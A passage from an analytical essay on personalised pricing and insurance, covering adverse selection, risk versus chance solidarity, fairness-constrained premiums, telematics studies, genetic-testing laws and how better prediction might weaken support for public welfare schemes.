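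The three-buyer example shows this objection can be right. If the seller has been picking out the £4 buyer, a single-price rule returns the price to £7 and that person goes without. The exemptions preserve part of the benefit. Under the state bill, a pensioner who shows proof of age can still get the lower price, but someone whose low budget the seller has inferred from browsing cannot. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, warned that the city bill would stop a restaurant from sending a "we miss you" offer to diners who had stopped coming. The state bill would apparently allow that offer, since it depends only on past purchases from the restaurant, but a discount for someone who left goods in an online basket would be harder to reconcile with the bill.

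The objection also assumes that low willingness to pay goes with low income. It often does, but a parent with no car and no nearby supermarket may have to accept a high delivery charge, while a wealthy shopper with time to compare sites may get a discount. One of the FTC's examples is a delivery company that charges more to people it believes cannot easily leave home. Whether a ban would hurt poorer buyers overall depends on which of these patterns is more common, and neither side has produced the household income figures needed to settle this. Discounts based on declared status, such as receipt of a benefit, seem a safer way to help people on low incomes than guesses about what they will pay.

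### Fairness, trust and solidarity

People accept some kinds of personalisation and oppose others. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 3,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States for *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*. Respondents were more willing to accept personalised services than the collection of personal data those services need. Majorities opposed personalised political campaigning in all three countries and personalised news sources in Germany and Britain, and the answers varied little with respondents' politics. These findings begin to answer the 2019 roadmap's question about where people welcome personalisation, and suggest that many people distinguish tailoring entertainment from tailoring what citizens learn about public life.

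The FTC cites research by Anna Priester and colleagues (2020), who found that people judged prices less fair when sellers used personal information to set them for individuals than when sellers set them for broader groups. This helps explain why student discounts rarely offend anyone, even though students pay less than others for the same cinema seat.

Unfairness and distrust are harms, but they are different from a loss of solidarity. Shoppers who all pay £7 are not supporting one another, and when personalisation raises one person's price to £10, the extra £3 goes to the seller. A customer who pays £4 still covers the £2 cost, so nobody else has to contribute. Where a business has large fixed costs, customers who pay more can help keep it open for those who pay less. Loyal British policyholders did in effect subsidise people who switched, but the loyal customers had not agreed to this and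 mostly did not know about it, so the subsidy was hardly a commitment to help.

Personalised prices could still damage solidarity indirectly. Neighbours who face the same price rise have a reason to complain together, and they may lose it if each sees a different price and suspects the others of getting a better deal. People who come to think that every institution is assessing them might also trust public services less. Both effects are plausible, but no published study appears to have tested either. Researchers could do so by telling a random half of shoppers that their neighbours had paid different prices, then asking all the shoppers whether they would keep a sum of money or give some of it to a local fund.

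## Personalised insurance, risk pooling and support for public provision

When a shop charges one customer more, it keeps the extra money. Insurance premiums, however, have to cover everyone's claims, so if some customers pay less, others usually have to pay more. Personalised premiums therefore change how much people contribute to one another's losses. The hypothetical insurance scheme in the 2019 roadmap also weakens public services.

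### Pooled and sorted premiums

Insurers start from a customer's expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size:

premium = (probability of loss × size of loss) + costs

Costs include administration and profit. They could also include a surcharge for loyal customers until Britain restricted the practice in 2022. The example below ignores these costs.

Suppose 100 people each face a possible loss of £10,000. Ninety have a 1% risk and ten have a 10% risk, so their expected losses are £100 and £1,000 each. Expected claims total £19,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart has to charge everyone £190, while one that can tell them apart will charge £100 or £1,000.

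If membership is voluntary, low-risk people who know their risk may leave the pool, because they pay £190 for cover that returns £100 on average. Most people will pay something extra to avoid a £10,000 loss, so the pool survives if all the low-risk people would pay up to £200. But if half of them would pay only £150, those 45 leave and the premium for the remaining 55 people rises to about £264. That is more than the other 45 low-risk people would pay, so they leave too, and the ten high-risk people then pay £1,000 each. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens faster if a rival insurer can identify low-risk people and offer them cover for £100.

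People who do not yet know their risk have a reason to want the pool. If each has a 90% chance of a £100 premium and a 10% chance of a £1,000 premium, the average is £190. Anyone who dislikes risk would rather pay £190 for certain, and might pay £200 for a guarantee against being reclassified into the £1,000 group. But people have to buy that guarantee before they learn their risk. After a genetic test or a year of tracked driving, those found to be low-risk no longer need it. Better prediction can therefore remove a form of protection that people would have wanted before they knew their risk.

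### What sorting leaves in place

People still share some losses after sorting. The 90 low-risk people can expect about one £10,000 loss a year between them, and their £100 premiums help compensate whoever suffers it. This is chance solidarity, in which people with the same expected loss share the cost of bad luck. Sorting does end risk solidarity, in which people with low expected losses subsidise people with high ones. At the pooled price, each low-risk person pays £90 more than their expected loss, and the combined £8,100 cuts each high-risk person's premium by £810.

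Like the roadmap, *From pool to profile* (Cevolini and Esposito, 2020) argues that pooling depends on shared uncertainty. It warns that algorithms could divide customers into "segments of one", which would almost automatically end risk pooling. *The Social Consequences of Algorithmic Forecasting* (EUI, 2022), a European University Institute memo on Esposito's research, adds that insurers might refuse to cover some high-risk customers.

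The warning is right about risk solidarity but overstates the threat to pooling. An insurer could know 100 people's exact probabilities of loss, charge them 100 different premiums and still use a common fund to pay those who suffer losses. Chance solidarity would end only if the insurer could predict each person's actual losses, and many losses remain unpredictable. In the introduction to their book on data and the welfare state, the political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm say that one of them fell ill while they were writing it. Treatment cost more than $250,000, and nothing in the patient's behaviour or family history had suggested the illness.

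Prainsack and Buyx define solidarity as accepting costs to help others. Chance solidarity also fits this definition poorly, since people can join such a pool purely to protect themselves. Risk solidarity fits better, at least when low-risk people know they are paying more than their expected loss and still support the arrangement.

### Choosing between actuarial fairness and solidarity

A premium is actuarially fair if it matches the customer's expected loss. Supporters of this standard argue that people should pay for the risk they bring, and that doing so gives them a reason to be careful. Supporters of solidarity reply that people should not have to pay more for risks that are not their fault.

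*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) offers regulators a way to choose a point between equal premiums and premiums based on individual risk. The regulator lists characteristics, such as sex, whose effect on premiums it wants to limit. Among customers who are otherwise alike, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. If α is 1, they all pay the same, and if it is 0, insurers can charge each person their full expected loss. Premiums must also cover the group's expected claims.

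Suppose a regulator treats risk level as the restricted characteristic in the example and sets α at 0.5, so high-risk people pay at most twice as much as low-risk people. If premiums just cover claims, low-risk people pay about £173 and high-risk people about £345. However, Zhang and colleagues' method chooses the permitted premiums with the smallest squared error relative to expected losses, which can produce a surplus.

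| Pricing rule | Low-risk premium | High-risk premium | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | £190 | £190 | £19,000 |
| Full sorting | £100 | £1,000 | £19,000 |
| α = 0.5, no surplus | £173 | £345 | £19,000 |
| α = 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' method | £223 | £446 | £24,500 |

Under the published method, low-risk people would pay more than if everyone paid the same, and the insurer would keep the difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low-risk premiums can exceed the uniform price when low-risk people are a large majority, and say the method can accommodate profit targets. A regulator seeking solidarity would need to set a profit target.

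The tests by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that limiting premium differences sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. In American health insurance data, with sex as the restricted characteristic, raising α from 0.01 to 0.8 increased the squared error only from 10.41 to 10.70. In simulated data where men and women had very different costs, the same change more than quadrupled the error.

Better prediction can make these choices more pressing. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) found that a machine-learning model predicted claims more accurately than a conventional statistical model but widened disparities on their fairness measures. They also discuss Ireland, where private health insurers must charge the same premium for a given plan whatever the customer's health. Such a rule needs a risk-equalisation scheme, which compensates insurers with costlier customers,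 because insurers otherwise have a strong incentive to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones.

### How far insurers individualise premiums

Car insurance provides some of the best evidence on personalised premiums, because a device or phone app can record speed, braking, cornering and night-time driving. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) used records from 2012 to 2016 on more than one million customers of a major American insurer. The insurer offered drivers possible discounts if they agreed to a short period of monitoring.

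Drivers who volunteered for a monitoring programme made 30% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a study summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They were also safer than other customers after monitoring ended. The programme therefore made people drive more carefully for a time and attracted people who were already careful.

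Jin and Vasserman estimate the total gain to customers and insurers at about $13 per driver per year. About two-thirds of this comes from safer driving, which prevents accidents, and the rest comes from prices that match risk more closely. The insurer did not share its monitoring scores, so it could charge safe drivers less than its rivals did and still make a larger profit on them. The rivals lost safer customers, much as the pool of 100 people did.

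Jin and Vasserman calculate that if the insurer were forced to share its scores to restore competition, insurers would invest less in monitoring, because rivals could use the results for free, and customers would be worse off overall.

Iversen and Rehm predict in the introduction to their book that tracked policies will soon dominate car insurance. They expect safe drivers to choose tracking, which raises premiums for everyone else and persuades still more drivers to switch. Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that this could happen more slowly. They estimate that customers would on average pay $93 to avoid monitoring, perhaps because they value privacy or dislike the effort of driving carefully. A driver who would pay that much will not accept tracking to save $50. However, the data end in 2016, and drivers may have become more used to tracking since.

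Other insurers have moved towards tracking. Iversen and Rehm's *An introduction to “Big Data and the Welfare State”* (2022) reports that John Hancock, one of the largest American life insurers, announced in 2018 that it would stop selling traditional policies and sell only ones that reward healthy behaviour recorded by phones and wearable devices. But such rewards personalise prices much less than premiums based on everything an insurer could predict about a person would.

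Cevolini and Esposito found that car insurers used driving data alongside traditional factors such as age and engine power, and that drivers with low scores usually missed out on a reward rather than paying a penalty. They considered life and health policies based on wearable devices a very limited business and called predictions about the industry highly speculative. *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?* (Cevolini and Esposito, 2025) still describes insurers as experimenting with new technology. Discounts can nevertheless reduce risk solidarity, because if claims do not fall enough to pay for them, customers who refuse tracking or score badly have to make up the difference.

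### Laws on genetic tests

Several governments treat genetic tests differently from other information about risk because people cannot change their genes, whereas drivers can earn a discount by braking more gently.

Since 8 October 2026, Australian law has prohibited life insurers from asking for genetic test results or using them to refuse cover or offer worse terms. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that insurers can still consider a diagnosed disease, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. They can also consider family history, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's genetic discrimination ban*. The law replaces an industry moratorium that let insurers ask for results from people who wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover. In *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (Australian Treasury,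 2026), the government says fear of losing insurance should not discourage people from taking tests that could save their lives.

Customers can volunteer favourable test results, and insurers can use them with written consent if this does not disadvantage the customer. That exception helps people who have a family history of a disease but have tested negative, though it could also weaken the pool. If people with good results reveal them and pay less, those with the same family history who don't disclose results will be at higher risk on average, and insurers may eventually charge them more because of that history.

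Britain relies on a voluntary code on genetic testing between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Insurers can ask for only one predictive result, from a test for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life cover. In 2024, 93% of new life policies were below that limit. The UK government's 2026 review, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, reports that insurers have not applied to add another condition in over 20 years and remain largely content. This suggests that adverse selection from genetic tests has been manageable so far, even though customers can know more about their genetic risks than their insurers do.

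The problem may grow as more people take tests. England's health service already carries out more than 870,000 genomic tests a year, and the government plans to offer a population-wide genomic service by the end of the decade. According to the British review, AI can also make accurate health predictions from existing data without a genetic test. A rule that covers only genetic information would not stop insurers from using these predictions.

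### From private sorting to public politics

In most rich countries, governments pool much of the risk of illness, unemployment and old age. They avoid adverse selection by making everyone join, and they usually base contributions on income rather than risk. In *Big Data and the Welfare State*, Iversen and Rehm (2022) explain how better prediction could weaken support for these arrangements.

One argument is that people who learn their own risks start to disagree about public insurance, because some discover that they pay in more than they can expect to get back. Better data also let private insurers identify low-risk people and offer them cheaper cover, which widens the disagreement by giving them an alternative to the public scheme.

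Suppose the 100 people in the example vote on a compulsory scheme that costs each of them £190. If nobody knows their risk and everyone dislikes risk, all 100 have a selfish reason to support it. If they know their risks but private insurers do not, some low-risk people may oppose the scheme, though others will prefer it to having no cover. Once private insurers can offer low-risk people a £100 premium, the 90 low-risk people, a majority, would all save money by abolishing the public scheme. In an earlier paper, *The Market for Creampuffs*, Iversen (2016) similarly concluded that better data can sometimes create majorities for private markets, depending on which party governs.

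A law on genetic tests can stop insurers from making the £100 offer to people with good results, but those people still know their results and may resent paying £190.

Income-based contributions make the outcome less clear. If contributions are proportional to income and average £190, a low-risk person on half the average income pays £95 for cover with an expected value of £100. That person gains from public insurance even if they know their risk is low. The people who would oppose it out of self-interest are mainly those with both low risks and higher incomes, and they may not be a majority.

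People who prefer private cover may also have to pay twice. If low-risk people still owe £190 to the public scheme, a £100 private policy brings their total to £290. Iversen and Rehm accept that this discourages people from leaving, and that well-off people who cannot leave may instead campaign for better public services. But the more people opt out, the weaker this deterrent becomes for everyone else. Two countries with similar data and risks could therefore end up with very different systems, depending on whether their laws let people leave the public scheme and take their contributions with them.

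### Evidence for the political step

Iversen and Rehm acknowledge that most of their evidence is indirect, because insurers and lenders keep their data and algorithms private. To study life insurance, they used the availability of reliable diagnostic tests and data on life expectancy after each diagnosis as a proxy for what insurers know. They argue that better information helped life insurance markets expand. This supports the claim that information makes private insurance more feasible, but growth in life insurance does not by itself reduce support for public healthcare.

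Their study of Swedish unemployment insurance is more relevant to public provision. Swedish unions are divided by occupation and run separate insurance funds, so some funds cover people who are much more likely to lose their jobs. When more of the cost moved from a common pool to the individual funds, the differences between the funds grew dramatically, until legislation reversed much of the increase. The case shows how quickly risk solidarity can shrink when each group pays for itself, although the immediate cause was a change in funding rather than better prediction of unemployment.

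American health insurance is similarly hard to interpret. Since the mid-1970s, many large companies have left state-wide pools and insured their own workers, which has reduced the subsidy from healthy to sick people. Iversen and Rehm present this as an example of fragmentation, but it began decades before smartphones and machine learning made detailed prediction easy.

Iversen and Rehm also found that better information about unemployment risk makes people's views on social policy more polarised. This is their most direct evidence for the roadmap's claim. But education, income and social circles also affect what people know about their job prospects and what they think of the welfare state. Iversen and Rehm argue that people increasingly learn about risk from others of the same class. An experiment would separate the effect of information from the effect of class if it gave accurate risk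 estimates to randomly chosen people and compared their support for a common fund with everyone else's.

Many people with private cover use it to supplement public provision. In Denmark, which has 5.8 million people, employers provide private health insurance to nearly 2.2 million private-sector workers. Iversen and Rehm see this as a sign of segmentation. Such insurance could reduce support for the public system if workers come to rely on private care, but the number of policies does not show that they want to pay less tax.

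### Why support for pooling might last

Knowing one's risk today does not remove uncertainty about the future. A healthy 30-year-old may have an accurate forecast for next year but little idea of what care they will need at 75. Public insurance protects that person if they become expensive to insure later. Private insurers find this hard to offer because they cannot guarantee that future young customers will pay for today's young people when they are old. They also struggle to cover lasting poverty, or recessions in which many people lose their jobs at once. Iversen and Rehm note that America's public health programmes for the old and the poor remain popular in an otherwise mostly private system. Some of that support comes from people who are not poor but might one day exhaust their savings on long-term care.

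Some low-risk people may also be willing to subsidise others. In the example, someone who cares about the ten high-risk people might consider the extra £90 reasonable. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Dixon and Anderson (2024) at the RAND Corporation, which found that people tend to accept some cross-subsidy in insurance as long as premiums still broadly reflect risk. That is evidence for limited risk solidarity, though people may feel differently about taxes than about commercial premiums.

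Prediction can also make solidarity cheaper by preventing losses. If everyone in the example had 30% fewer losses, the pooled premium would fall from £190 to £133, and the subsidy from each low-risk person would fall from £90 to £63. This assumption is generous, since the 30% reduction in Jin and Vasserman's study applied only to volunteers while they were being monitored. Those drivers also accepted monitoring in return for possible discounts, so a car insurer that did not reward safe driving might prevent fewer accidents.
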